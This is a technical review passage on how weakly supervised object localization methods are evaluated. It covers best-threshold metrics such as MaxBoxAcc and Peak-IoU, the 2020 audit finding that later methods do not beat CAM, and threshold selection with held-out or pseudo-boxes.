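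The other argument for hit rates is that most older WSOL papers report them at δ = 0.5, so dropping them would make new results hard to compare with old ones. Murtaza and colleagues recommend mean IoU in their main text but suggest reporting both in their supplement. Reporting both seems better, provided they come from the same boxes. It takes almost no extra work, and if the two metrics rank methods differently, readers can see that they shouldn't rely on the ranking.

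### Small gains and the centre blob

The centred blob from the first section is a more realistic baseline for judging a method than a hit rate of 0%. The blob doesn't depend on the image, but at δ = 0.5 it scores 52.5% on ImageNet and 59.7% on CUB, only 11.0 and 9.1 points below CAM. Thresholding the blob leaves a disc, so choosing its best threshold amounts to choosing the best size for one centred box.

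Under the same scoring, the largest average gain over CAM by any later method was 0.3 points on ImageNet (CutMix) and 2.0 points on CUB (ADL). Some tuned models did worse than the blob, including HaS (57.7%) and ACoL (59.5%) on CUB with InceptionV3. Of the CUB models that Choe and colleagues trained with random settings, 66% scored below the blob.

The blob also shows how a method could gain about a point without finding better evidence. Suppose a new training method spreads the heatmap across the middle of the frame in 4% of the images, all of which CAM misses. If a centred box happens to be a hit in a quarter of them, the hit rate rises by 1 point.

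Averaging over cut-offs helps only a little. Under MaxBoxAccV2, the blob scores 48.9% on ImageNet and CAM 62.4%, a lead of 13.5 points. (The supplement to the 2020 conference paper repeats the blob's old score of 52.5% under MaxBoxAccV2, which looks like a copying error.)

Qiu uses a stricter control for chest X-rays, moving each box without resizing it. CAM and Grad-CAM clearly beat this control on only two to four of seven findings in ChestX-ray14, and on two of eight in a second dataset, CheXlocalize. A fixed box is enough to locate the eighth finding in ChestX-ray14, cardiomegaly. Leaving it out lowered CAM's average from 49.0% to 41.7%.

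## Comparing methods at their best thresholds

No single score threshold suits every method, so an evaluator can try many thresholds and score each method at its best one. Choe and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and used it to recheck four years of reported progress.

### One threshold for the whole test set

BoxAcc(τ, δ), the formula from the first section, is the share of test images whose box reaches an IoU of δ when the evaluator thresholds every heatmap at τ. MaxBoxAcc is the highest value it takes at any threshold:

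MaxBoxAcc(δ) = max_τ BoxAcc(τ, δ)

The best threshold, τ*, is the one that gives the maximum score. In practice, the evaluator tries many candidates, 1,000 according to Murtaza and colleagues.

The table shows the IoU of heatmaps A and B at several thresholds.

| Threshold τ | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
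| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Heatmap B scores higher than heatmap A at the usual threshold, τ = 0.2. But A scores higher when each heatmap uses its best threshold, since A reaches an IoU of 1.0 at τ = 0.12 and B never exceeds 0.56. MaxBoxAcc shows this difference only at a strict cut-off such as δ = 0.7, because both heatmaps count as hits at δ = 0.5.

MaxBoxAcc also removes the reward for flattening heatmaps. Taking the square root of every value in A turned it from a miss into a hit at τ = 0.2. If a method did this to all its heatmaps, τ* would change, but thresholding could still produce the same masks, so MaxBoxAcc would stay the same.

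Each method has its own τ* for each network and dataset, but all the images in a test set share it. Suppose a test set has two images, one with heatmap A and the other with the square root of A. The box fits the object exactly at thresholds between 0.10 and 0.15 for the first image, and between 0.32 and 0.39 for the second. At δ = 0.7, MaxBoxAcc is therefore 50%, although a separate threshold for each image would give 100%. This is why normalization still affects the score.

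With this measure, the evaluator doesn't have to pick a threshold in advance, but each score still comes from one threshold, which the evaluator finds by comparing boxes with human annotations. Choe and colleagues describe the measure as independent of the threshold, and *MinMaxCAM* (2021), a later paper that adopted it, calls it "threshold-free", which are both a little misleading.

Even the best threshold can't separate an object from its background if the heatmap scores some of the background higher than some of the object. Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck on a lake. Suppose a patch of the duck's head makes the label "duck" 80% likely, its body 70%, water 40% and its feet 30%. A heatmap with exactly these values would accurately reflect the evidence, but any threshold low enough to include the feet would also include the water. They prove that a perfect threshold exists only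 if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the class as every part of the background.

### The gains that papers had reported

On the CUB bird photographs, the best published Top-1 accuracy rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for ADL, which Choe and Shim presented as a new record. These scores come from different networks, but ADL's published scores were also higher than CAM's on the same network, by 9.3 points on InceptionV3 and 15.3 points on VGG16.

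The papers reporting these gains chose their thresholds differently. CAM and CutMix used fixed fractions of the peak, the HaS paper chose a value by "observing a few qualitative results", SPG used a grid search, and ADL's threshold depended on the network. Choe and colleagues suspected that these differences had made some methods look better than they were.

### How the audit worked

They retrained CAM and the five later methods on three networks (VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50) and three datasets (ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages), which makes 54 combinations. For each combination they drew 30 random settings, trained a model with each, and kept the setting that localized best on a held-out labelled split. This took about 9,000 GPU-hours, even though the search on ImageNet used only a tenth of the training images. They trained every method with the same batch size, for 50 passes through the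 data on CUB and 10 on the other two datasets.

The researchers drew settings from all feasible values, including many that no experienced user would try, to keep their own preferences out of the search. Learning rates, for instance, ranged from 0.00001, which barely trains the model, to 1, at which training always breaks down.

Giving each method 30 draws probably favours the simpler ones. CAM has two settings to search, the learning rate and the resolution of the heatmap. SPG has those two and six thresholds of its own, so 30 draws cover far less of its range. Some draws were also wasted, because 43% of ACoL's training runs on CUB and 37% of SPG's failed to converge. Choe and colleagues count this sensitivity as a drawback of the later methods, and it is one for a user with little time to tune. But the audit may understate what those methods can do with careful tuning.

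### What the audit found

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the journal version, gives the most complete results. The table shows CAM's scores, averaged over the three networks, and how many percentage points above or below CAM each later method scored.

| Method | ImageNet (MaxBoxAccV2) | CUB (mPxAP) | OpenImages (mPxAP) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
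| HaS | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

None of the later methods beats CAM overall, and the only gain in any column is 0.2 points for HaS on ImageNet. Only the ImageNet column uses best thresholds; the other two use mPxAP, a mask measure that covers all thresholds at once. The result was similar when Choe and colleagues scored the CUB models with boxes at their best thresholds. ADL tied with CAM, and the other four were 0.3 to 3.6 points behind.

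Results vary a lot between networks, which the averages don't show. Of the 45 comparisons behind the table (five methods, three networks and three datasets), the later method beats CAM in 10, ties in one and loses in 34. On CUB with ResNet50, four of the five methods beat CAM, with HaS 3.5 points ahead. On CUB with VGG16, only ADL beats CAM and HaS is 4.2 points behind, so a paper that tested a single network could have found either result.

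The journal version also tested GC-Net, a newer method that predicts the object's shape directly. Its published Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, 49.1%, was the highest of the seven methods, but in the audit it scored 9.9 points below CAM.

Choe and colleagues also looked at how the 30 settings affected HaS, ACoL and ADL, which all hide or erase part of the evidence during training. All three did better the less they erased. This is a separate reason to doubt the later methods, because erasing distinguishes them from CAM. However, the result depends on the audit's training schedule, and a network that learns from partly hidden objects may need longer to train.

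### Conference and journal versions

The conference paper from earlier in 2020 reported smaller differences. The results differ partly because they come from different checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. For the conference paper, Choe and colleagues used the checkpoint that localized best on the held-out images. They later decided this was inappropriate because localization accuracy fluctuates so much early in training that a peak there is mostly noise. They switched to the final checkpoint in the paper's supplement and used it again in the journal version.

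The measures changed too. ImageNet went from MaxBoxAcc to MaxBoxAccV2, CUB went from MaxBoxAcc to MaxBoxAccV2 and then to mPxAP, and OpenImages went from PxAP to its average over classes, mPxAP. These are the overall differences from CAM in each version:

| Version | Checkpoint | HaS | ACoL | SPG | ADL | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Best | +0.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
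| Conference supplement | Final | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Journal paper | Final | −1.4 | −3.7 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.5 |

The ranking of the five later methods changes between versions of the audit. HaS is first in the conference paper and third in the journal version, while SPG moves from last to second. The audit therefore gives little evidence of how these methods rank against each other. In all three versions, however, none of them clearly improves on CAM.

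### Accuracy at every threshold

Choe and colleagues plotted each method's BoxAcc against τ to show how a fixed threshold can mislead. The curves peak at different thresholds but at about the same height. On ImageNet, the six methods' MaxBoxAcc scores in the conference paper, averaged over networks, range only from 62.1% to 63.8%.

In one example, a photograph of a duck, CAM's heatmap has a sharp peak on the duck's face, while those from HaS and ACoL spread over more of the body. The spread-out heatmaps look better and give larger boxes at a fixed threshold. But when each method uses its best threshold, the boxes fit the duck about equally well.

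### How much of the lost progress was due to thresholds?

The conference paper called the earlier improvements "illusory" and blamed fixed thresholds and unequal use of labels. The journal version says more cautiously that the improvements "may be an overestimation". The caution is justified, because the audit changed several things at once. It used each method's best threshold, gave every method the same training schedule and number of labelled images for tuning, and scored localization separately from classification.

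Some evidence helps separate these causes. Choe and colleagues also list Top-1 accuracies from their rerun, again at the best threshold, next to the published ones. The table shows a later method's lead over CAM, in points, for the ten cases where both have a published score on the same network and dataset.

| Dataset and network | Later method | Published lead | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
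| ImageNet, VGG16 | ACoL | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | ADL | +2.1 | −1.1 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | CutMix | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | CutMix | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| CUB, VGG16 | ACoL | +8.8 | −1.0 |
| CUB, VGG16 | ADL | +15.3 | −6.6 |
| CUB, InceptionV3 | SPG | +2.9 | +4.5 |
| CUB, InceptionV3 | ADL | +9.3 | −5.2 |
| CUB, InceptionV3 | CutMix | +8.8 | +7.9 |
| CUB, ResNet50 | CutMix | +5.4 | −1.6 |

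Seven of the ten leads disappear or reverse even though both columns use Top-1, so the switch to a measure that ignores classification can't be the whole explanation.

On ImageNet, the leads over CAM shrank mainly because CAM improved. Its Top-1 accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.5% on VGG16 and from 46.3% to 51.8% on ResNet50, while ACoL and ADL stayed within half a point of their published VGG16 scores. Either a better threshold or a better learning rate for CAM would produce this pattern.

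ADL's reversal on CUB has a different cause. With VGG16, its Top-1 accuracy fell from 52.4% to 39.2%. Choe and colleagues attribute the drop to the shorter training schedule, which left the network worse at identifying species. ADL's GT-known accuracy hardly changed (75.4% published, 75.6% in the rerun), so its boxes were as good as before. At the best threshold, its GT-known accuracy was still 4.6 points higher than CAM's on this network.

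According to the supplement, changing the number of training passes and the batch size moves MaxBoxAcc by about 10 points, which is more than any average gap between CAM and the five methods in the audit.

A direct test would score the same trained models at both τ = 0.2 and each method's best threshold. The curves contain this information, but neither version of the paper tabulates it. The audit shows that a fixed threshold can create an apparent gain and that the later methods don't beat CAM under one common procedure, but it doesn't show that thresholds account for most of the gains that disappeared.

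### Peak-IoU and Peak-T

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Localization Map*, using masks instead of boxes. Zhang and Wei had also led the work on ACoL and SPG, so they were partly checking their own methods, as Choe and Shim were with ADL.

They outlined the objects in 44,271 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, leaving out those in which the object's pixels were ambiguous. They then thresholded each heatmap at many evenly spaced thresholds T on a scale from 0 to 255, and measured the IoU between each resulting mask and the human one. Plotting IoU against T gives an IoU-Threshold curve. Peak-IoU is the highest IoU on this curve, and Peak-T is the threshold at which it occurs. Peak-IoU resembles MaxBoxAcc but needs no box or overlap cut-off.

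These are the results for the 21,120 images they kept for testing, using InceptionV3. The last column converts Peak-T to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Method | Peak-IoU (%) | Peak-T | As τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 50.13 | 38 | 0.15 |
| HaS | 51.44 | 38 | 0.15 |
| ACoL | 51.90 | 65 | 0.25 |
| SPG | 51.76 | 37 | 0.15 |
| ADL | 49.96 | 42 | 0.16 |
| CutMix | 50.97 | 34 | 0.13 |

The largest gain over CAM is 1.8 points, for ACoL. That may be too high, because another table in the paper gives CAM's score on the same network and images as 51.17. If that score is right, ACoL's lead is 0.7 points and CutMix is slightly worse than CAM. The choice of network matters more than either lead, since CAM scores 44.89 on VGG16.

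Zhang and colleagues say the methods rank differently by masks than by boxes, but their numbers don't support any precise order. They describe CAM as better than SPG and CutMix, but it scores below both in the table above. ACoL has the highest Peak-IoU here, yet it came last of the six on ImageNet in the journal version of the audit. The only finding the two studies share is that the differences are small.

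The Peak-T column also gives evidence about the cause of the lost progress. ACoL's best threshold is well above the others, so a shared threshold could easily distort its comparison with CAM. But the other five methods score best at thresholds between 0.13 and 0.16, so a shared threshold near 0.15 would have been nearly fair to all five, at least for masks on this network. This makes thresholds a less likely explanation for the ImageNet gains of HaS, SPG, ADL and CutMix, although the best thresholds for boxes may be further apart.

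Zhang and colleagues treat a higher Peak-T as better because the object then looks brighter in the heatmap. The brightness may help a viewer, but it doesn't make the outline more accurate. In the running example, A reaches its best IoU at any T from 26 to 38, and B at any T up to 63, although B's best mask is much worse. Taking the square root of A's values would raise A's best range of T to 81–98 without changing the masks that thresholding can produce.

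Their own method, Self-Enhancement Maps (SEM), shows the same thing on real photographs. It finds the brightest pixels in a heatmap and highlights every pixel whose features in the network resemble theirs. SEM raised ADL's Peak-T from 42 to 144 but its Peak-IoU by only one point, while it raised CAM's Peak-IoU from 50.13 to 55.67. Scoring at the best threshold can therefore detect an improvement, so the small differences between the earlier methods are stronger evidence that those methods localize about equally well.

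### The best threshold comes from the test labels

The main objection to MaxBoxAcc is that the evaluator uses the human-drawn boxes in the test set to find τ*. WSOL is supposed to work without boxes, and someone using it on new photographs wouldn't have any. Murtaza and colleagues argue that the resulting scores overstate how well a method would do in practice.

*Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022), which introduced the SCM method, also says that choosing the threshold this way violates the principle of WSOL. It therefore adds an evaluation on the 1,000 extra bird photographs that Choe and colleagues collected. But it still reports MaxBoxAcc and MaxBoxAccV2, which by definition use the best threshold for whichever images are scored, so changing the images doesn't answer the objection.

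The audit is also somewhat inconsistent. Its rules reserve the test images for the final score and forbid checking them repeatedly with different model configurations, but trying 1,000 thresholds on those images is similar.

Choe and colleagues reply that the evaluation should rate the heatmap separately from how its values are scaled. On this view, MaxBoxAcc measures how well heatmaps could locate objects if someone knew the best threshold. It gives every method the benefit of that threshold and doesn't require any method to be ready for use.

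Comparing methods at their best thresholds seems a good way to rank heatmaps. Overfitting to the test set is unlikely to be a serious problem, because the evaluator chooses only one number using thousands of images. The larger problem is that a user doesn't know τ* and may do much worse with a guess, so it would be wrong to quote MaxBoxAcc as the accuracy to expect on new photographs.

Using each method's best threshold can also help some methods more than others. At δ = 0.5, heatmap A is a hit at any threshold above 0 and up to 0.15, and heatmap B at any threshold above 0 and up to 0.25. They tie on MaxBoxAcc, but B is safer for someone who has to guess the threshold. At δ = 0.7, only A can succeed, and only at thresholds between 0.10 and 0.15. MaxBoxAcc gives the peak accuracy but not the width of the peak, so it helps to publish the whole curve of accuracy against τ as well.

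## Which labels set the threshold

The human boxes on the test images, which MaxBoxAcc uses, are only one possible source of τ. The options run from the most human labelling to the least:

| Source of τ | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test boxes | Human boxes on the scored images | MaxBoxAcc |
| Held-out labelled split | Human boxes on other images | Kim and colleagues' choice of p for IVR |
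| Pseudo-boxes | A program that draws boxes on other images | The protocol of Murtaza and colleagues |
| The heatmap alone | No boxes | Otsu's method |

The evaluator also has to choose the model, meaning the training settings and the checkpoint. This choice can be based on different labels from the choice of τ, so it helps to consider the two separately.

### Why class labels aren't enough

WSOL methods already train on class labels, so it would be convenient if those labels could settle τ too. The duck on the lake from Choe and colleagues shows why they can't: no τ keeps the feet, at 0.3, and drops the water, at 0.4. Their lemma, the condition for a perfect τ to exist, requires the ratio

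α = p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water)

to be at least 1 for every pairing of an object part with a background part. Here it is only 0.75. Bayes' rule shows where a low ratio comes from:

α = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] × [p(water) / p(feet)]

The first factor is small because photographs of ducks show a lot of lake and little of the feet. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* suggests collecting more photographs in which the feet are prominent, or adding photographs of lakes without ducks. If 40 of every 100 water patches in the training set come from duck photographs, adding 50 patches from empty lakes for every 100 existing ones lowers p(duck | water) from 0.40 to 40/150, or 0.27. A τ of 0.28 then separates the duck from everything else.

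Even then, no one could choose 0.28 from class labels alone, because someone has to say which patches count as the object. If the task were to locate only the duck's head, the probabilities would be the same, but τ would have to be above the body's 0.7.

Choe and colleagues conclude that no WSOL method can be correct when α is below 1. That seems too strong, because the lemma only covers methods that score each patch by its class probability and then apply a threshold. A method that also used colour or edges might recover the feet, and a box that misses the feet can still easily reach an IoU of 0.5. The lemma is a good reason to use some information besides class labels, but that information doesn't have to be boxes drawn by people.

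### A held-out labelled split

Choe and colleagues' answer was to allow a fixed number of human labels and give every method the same ones. They divided each dataset into three parts that share no images:

| Dataset | Class labels only, for training | Boxes or masks, for tuning | Boxes or masks, for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | About 1.2 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CUB | 5,994 | 1,000 | 5,794 |
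| OpenImages | 29,819 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The ImageNet tuning images come from ImageNetV2, which other researchers built as a new test set. It had no boxes, so the team drew 18,532. For CUB, they collected five new photographs per species from Flickr and removed any that duplicated the original dataset.

Training settings that do well on the held-out images also tend to do well on the test images. Choe and colleagues ranked each method's 30 settings on both sets of images and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for all six methods.

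Yet they used the split only to choose the model, and chose τ using the test boxes. Choosing τ on the split as well would have needed no extra labels and answered the main objection to MaxBoxAcc.

### Training on the labels instead

Anyone who has these held-out boxes could also train on them. To test this, Choe and colleagues built a few-shot baseline, a network trained on the held-out split to label each pixel as object or background. Where the labels were boxes, they treated every pixel inside a box as object. They used a fifth of the split to choose settings, then trained on all of it.

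| Model | ImageNet (MaxBoxAccV2) | CUB (mPxAP) | OpenImages (mPxAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Few-shot baseline | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

These are means over three networks. The text of the journal paper gives higher few-shot means for CUB and OpenImages, 86.1 and 75.2, which don't match its table. The baseline's advantage over CAM depends heavily on the network. On VGG16 it is only 0.8 to 1.6 points, and ADL beats the baseline on CUB. On CUB, the baseline leads CAM by about 19 points with InceptionV3 and about 23 with ResNet50.

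With ResNet50, one labelled image per class was enough to overtake CAM on CUB and OpenImages, and three per class were enough on ImageNet. CUB is especially easy because all 200 of its classes are birds, so one image per class gives 200 examples of the same kind of object.

This is a strong argument against using boxes for tuning if the goal is only to locate objects. It matters less for finding out what a classifier used, because the few-shot network is a different model and its output doesn't explain the classifier.

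### Where pseudo-boxes come from

Murtaza and colleagues object that a real WSOL user wouldn't have the held-out boxes either. They replace them with pseudo-boxes from three sources:

- Selective Search, an older program that merges similar neighbouring regions of an image into candidate objects. It involves no training.
- A region proposal network (RPN), which learns from human boxes, without class names, to propose boxes and score how likely each is to contain an object.
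- CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text from the internet. Given the class name as a prompt, it yields a heatmap. Otsu's method thresholds this heatmap, and the largest resulting box becomes the pseudo-box.

Selective Search and the RPN propose many boxes per image. Murtaza and colleagues keep the top-scoring 20%, discard those that don't contain the peak of an ordinary classifier's CAM heatmap, and use the classifier to choose among the rest.

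They compared the results with the human boxes on the held-out images, using mean IoU in percent:

| Source | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Search | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| RPN | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| CLIP | 68.8 | 64.4 |

Selective Search does poorly largely because the wrong candidate box is chosen. Picking the best one in each image would have given 64.1 on CUB. The RPN does better mainly because of its own box scores. According to Murtaza and colleagues' supplement, taking the RPN's highest-scoring box gives 69.8 on CUB, and the CAM peak and the classifier add only 1.4 points, compared with 7.1 on ImageNet.

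### Taking the threshold off the test images

Murtaza and colleagues trained eight methods, each with at least 180 combinations of training settings. They then chose the model on either the test images or the held-out images, did the same for τ, and tried all four combinations.

The table gives hit rates at δ = 0.5, in percent. The model is always selected on the held-out images. In the "test boxes" columns, the model is selected using human boxes, and only τ is set on the test set. In the other columns, the model and τ are both selected using the named boxes.

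| Method | CUB: test boxes | Held-out human boxes | RPN | CLIP | ImageNet: test boxes | Held-out human boxes | RPN | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 70.40 | 69.20 | 68.93 | 67.98 | 64.06 | 63.88 | 62.89 | 63.88 |
| HaS | 75.49 | 74.68 | 74.02 | 73.24 | 63.94 | 63.86 | 62.08 | 63.06 |
| ACoL | 74.64 | 73.50 | 73.83 | 72.21 | 63.70 | 63.48 | 61.31 | 62.80 |
| ADL | 75.83 | 72.73 | 75.85 | 74.73 | 65.28 | 65.20 | 62.30 | 65.04 |
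| NL-CCAM | 65.58 | 62.44 | 64.84 | 62.54 | 60.63 | 60.52 | 60.52 | 60.56 |
| TS-CAM | 89.52 | 88.85 | 88.90 | 88.95 | 66.75 | 66.65 | 64.97 | 65.32 |
| SCM | 91.56 | 90.26 | 92.00 | 92.16 | 61.76 | 61.76 | 60.21 | 61.38 |
| SAT | 91.33 | 90.86 | 91.71 | 89.93 | 70.12 | 69.46 | 64.78 | 69.05 |

Choosing τ on held-out human boxes instead of the test boxes lowers the average by 1.5 points on CUB and 0.2 on ImageNet. MaxBoxAcc therefore only slightly overstates the accuracy that someone with held-out boxes can get. The larger drop on CUB probably comes from its smaller held-out split, since 1,000 images give a noisier estimate of the best τ than 10,000.

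These small drops can still change a ranking, even though the heatmaps stay the same and only the images used to choose τ differ. Among ADL, HaS and ACoL on CUB, ADL falls from first to third because it loses 3.1 points while the other two lose about one. SAT also overtakes SCM.

However, ADL's fall seems to come from an unlucky choice of one threshold. It loses only about half a point at δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.7, where the evaluator picks τ separately, and it stays second of the three methods on the average over the three cut-offs. With pseudo-boxes from the RPN or CLIP, it is first again. It seems safer to call the three methods tied than to trust any of these rankings.

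The RPN causes a more serious change on ImageNet. SAT leads TS-CAM by 2.8 points with held-out human boxes but trails it by 0.2 with RPN boxes. About half of SAT's loss comes from the choice of model and half from the choice of τ. The model selected with RPN boxes scores 67.08% at its best test threshold, 3 points below the model selected with human boxes, and the τ chosen with RPN boxes lowers its score by another 2.3 points.

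Averaged over the eight methods, RPN boxes score slightly higher than human boxes on CUB (78.8% against 77.8%) and lower on ImageNet (62.4% against 64.4%). CLIP comes within half a point of human boxes on both datasets. The RPN's higher score on CUB may come from a τ that happened to work better, so it doesn't show that the RPN's boxes are more accurate than human ones.

### When the pseudo-boxes are bad

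With Selective Search, the hit rate on CUB falls to 22.79% for CAM and 28.04% for SAT, and none of the eight methods gets above 32%. On ImageNet, the same methods score between 46% and 57%.

Most of the loss in score comes from the choice of τ. CAM's Selective Search model still reaches 61.20% at its best test threshold, and SAT's reaches 91.33%, the same as with human boxes. ADL's model, however, scores only 32.08% even at its best threshold, so using Selective Search had already led to a poor choice of model.

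With Selective Search, HaS scores 22.43% at δ = 0.5 but 27.09% at the stricter δ = 0.7. Every hit at 0.7 is also a hit at 0.5, so the two scores can't come from the same set of boxes. They come from different values of τ, and the value chosen for δ = 0.7 would also have given a higher score at δ = 0.5.

In another experiment in the same paper, Murtaza and colleagues randomly resized, shifted and stretched the human boxes on CUB, at ten levels of noise, and used them to choose CAM models. Even the noisiest boxes led to models that localized about as well as those chosen with clean boxes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the experiment tested the choice of model, not of τ, and the errors in the boxes went in both directions.

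Heatmap A shows why the direction matters. Suppose the pseudo-boxes are the right size, 6×6, but one pixel too far to the side. The evaluator still picks the right τ, because the 6×6 box from the heatmap matches them best, with an IoU of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the 8×8 box and 0.44 for the 4×4 one. If the pseudo-boxes cover only the central 4×4 square, the evaluator picks a τ that cuts off the object's outer ring, and the resulting box has an IoU of 0.44 with the real object. Random errors can average out over many images, but boxes that are consistently too small or too large bias the choice of τ. Selective Search probably makes a consistent size error on birds, although the paper doesn't report the sizes of its boxes.

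Anyone using pseudo-boxes should therefore compare a few dozen of them with human boxes first. This takes some human labelling, but much less than a full split.

### Using only the heatmap

Otsu's method sets the threshold without box labels. Murtaza and colleagues combined it with models chosen by classification accuracy, so they used no localization labels to choose either the threshold or the model. With this setup, CAM's hit rate on CUB was 32.99% when they chose the model on the test images and 29.37% when they chose it on the held-out images.

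They present this as the cost of doing without boxes, but it combines two costs. Their supplement also lists scores for models chosen by classification accuracy that appear to use the best test threshold. If these are the same models, the difference is due to Otsu's method:

| Method | CUB: best τ | CUB: Otsu | ImageNet: best τ | ImageNet: Otsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 66.98 | 32.99 | 61.48 | 46.29 |
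| HaS | 67.62 | 37.00 | 61.69 | 37.82 |
| ACoL | 66.62 | 46.59 | 61.98 | 50.46 |
| ADL | 67.82 | 40.97 | 62.81 | 39.80 |
| NL-CCAM | 64.15 | 52.67 | 58.42 | 49.80 |
| TS-CAM | 88.36 | 51.77 | 56.40 | 6.48 |
| SCM | 88.47 | 30.82 | 57.92 | 47.55 |
| SAT | 79.70 | 69.60 | 64.94 | 64.59 |

For CAM on CUB, choosing the model without boxes lowers the score by 3.4 points (70.40% to 66.98%), and using Otsu's method to set the threshold lowers it by another 34. With Otsu's method, SCM also drops from first place to last on CUB, and NL-CCAM rises from last to second.

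The boxes are often near the object but the wrong size. On CUB, 74% of CAM's boxes reach an IoU of 0.3, but only 33% reach 0.5. This would fit Otsu's tendency to put the dimmer part of an object in the background. TS-CAM's 6.48% on ImageNet is harder to explain. Only 12% of its boxes reach even 0.3, so a fault in the code or the heatmaps seems more likely than a poor threshold.

Otsu's method works reasonably well for some heatmaps. SAT loses only 0.4 points on ImageNet with it, and the CLIP pseudo-boxes, which also depend on Otsu, have a mean IoU within 1.4 points of the result from the best of 1,000 thresholds. So these results don't rule out working without boxes. The comparison would have been more useful if it had included a fixed τ of 0.2, which many papers used and which also needs no boxes.

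### An impossible result on ImageNet

Some of the ImageNet scores can't all describe the same models. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the model on the test images, three methods did better with τ from the held-out human boxes than with the best τ for the test images:

| Method | Model from test, best test τ | Model from test, held-out τ | Model from held-out, best test τ | Model from held-out, held-out τ |
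|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaS | 63.77 | 63.86 | 63.94 | 63.86 |
| ACoL | 62.93 | 63.48 | 63.70 | 63.48 |
| ADL | 65.11 | 65.20 | 65.28 | 65.20 |

For the same model and list of thresholds, the second column can't exceed the first, because the first is the highest score at any τ.

The likely explanation is that the second column describes different models from the first. The second column is identical to the fourth, and the two also agree at δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.7 in the supplement. If the second column belongs to the models chosen on held-out images, it should be compared with the third column, which is higher in all three cases, as expected.

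The models chosen on the test images score lower there than the ones chosen elsewhere, which may be because they were selected by mean IoU instead of hit rate. The supplement lists a mean IoU of 58.49 for HaS's test-chosen model and 58.39 for what appears to be the held-out choice. Neither version of the paper discusses the discrepancy.

The third and fourth columns are therefore safer to compare, and the main table above uses them. They still aren't perfectly consistent, since ACoL at δ = 0.7 scores 39.11% with the held-out τ and 39.03% with the supposedly best one. The discrepancies are all under 0.6 points, which is too small to affect the results on CUB but larger than many of the gaps between methods on ImageNet.

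### Later methods against CAM

Some methods published after the 2020 audit beat CAM, although the audit itself found no clear progress since CAM. With τ set on held-out human boxes, TS-CAM leads CAM by 19.7 points on CUB and 2.8 on ImageNet, and SAT leads by 21.7 and 5.6. Both methods also beat CAM on the two datasets with RPN or CLIP boxes. SCM has a similar lead on CUB but is 2.1 points behind CAM on ImageNet.

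These three methods use a vision transformer, while CAM uses ResNet50, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the network. But F-CAM, also in the supplement, runs on ResNet50 and learns to upscale heatmaps to full resolution. It scores 89.83% on CUB at its best test threshold, compared with 70.40% for CAM, so a transformer isn't necessary for a gain of this size. F-CAM depends heavily on box labels for choosing the model, and its score falls to 24.95% when classification accuracy is used instead.

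Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *TeD-Loc*, list higher scores for several newer methods. TeD-Loc itself trains a network to tell object patches from background patches, using CLIP heatmaps as rough labels and CLIP's representation of each class name as a target. GenPromp finds objects with the help of an image generator. The figures are hit rates at δ = 0.5:

| Method | Network for localization | ImageNet | CUB |
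|---|---|---|---|
| LCTR (2022) | DeiT-S | 68.7 | 92.4 |
| CATR (2023) | DeiT-S | 69.2 | 94.9 |
| GenPromp (2023) | Stable Diffusion | 75.0 | 98.0 |
| DA-WSOL (2024) | ResNet50 | 71.8 | 88.4 |
| BAS (2024) | InceptionV3 | 72.0 | 94.6 |
| TeD-Loc (2025) | ViT-EVA-L | 75.6 | 98.7 |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because the methods use different networks and the scores may not come from the same procedure. SAT's published score on CUB was 98.45%, but Murtaza and colleagues got only 92.14% when they reran it, even though they chose both the model and τ on the test images. The 6-point difference must come from something other than that choice, such as the training schedule.

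The same paper's CUB entries for TS-CAM and SCM are also wrong. Each has a higher Top-1 accuracy than GT-known accuracy, which is impossible. The columns have probably shifted, which would make the hit rates 87.7% for TS-CAM and 96.6% for SCM.

### Are pseudo-boxes still weak supervision?

Murtaza and colleagues call their protocol realistic because nobody has to draw boxes for the new dataset. That is true of all three sources, but the RPN learned from boxes that people drew on other photographs. Murtaza and colleagues name Pascal VOC and MS-COCO as typical training sets for it, and MS-COCO includes thousands of labelled birds. An RPN trained on MS-COCO has effectively had box supervision for birds, the only kind of object in CUB. Selective Search, which fails, has had no box supervision.

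CLIP's pseudo-boxes are the easiest to justify as weak supervision, because CLIP learned from text rather than boxes. They also work nearly as well as human-drawn boxes for setting τ. But CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, far more data than any of the classifiers in these comparisons.

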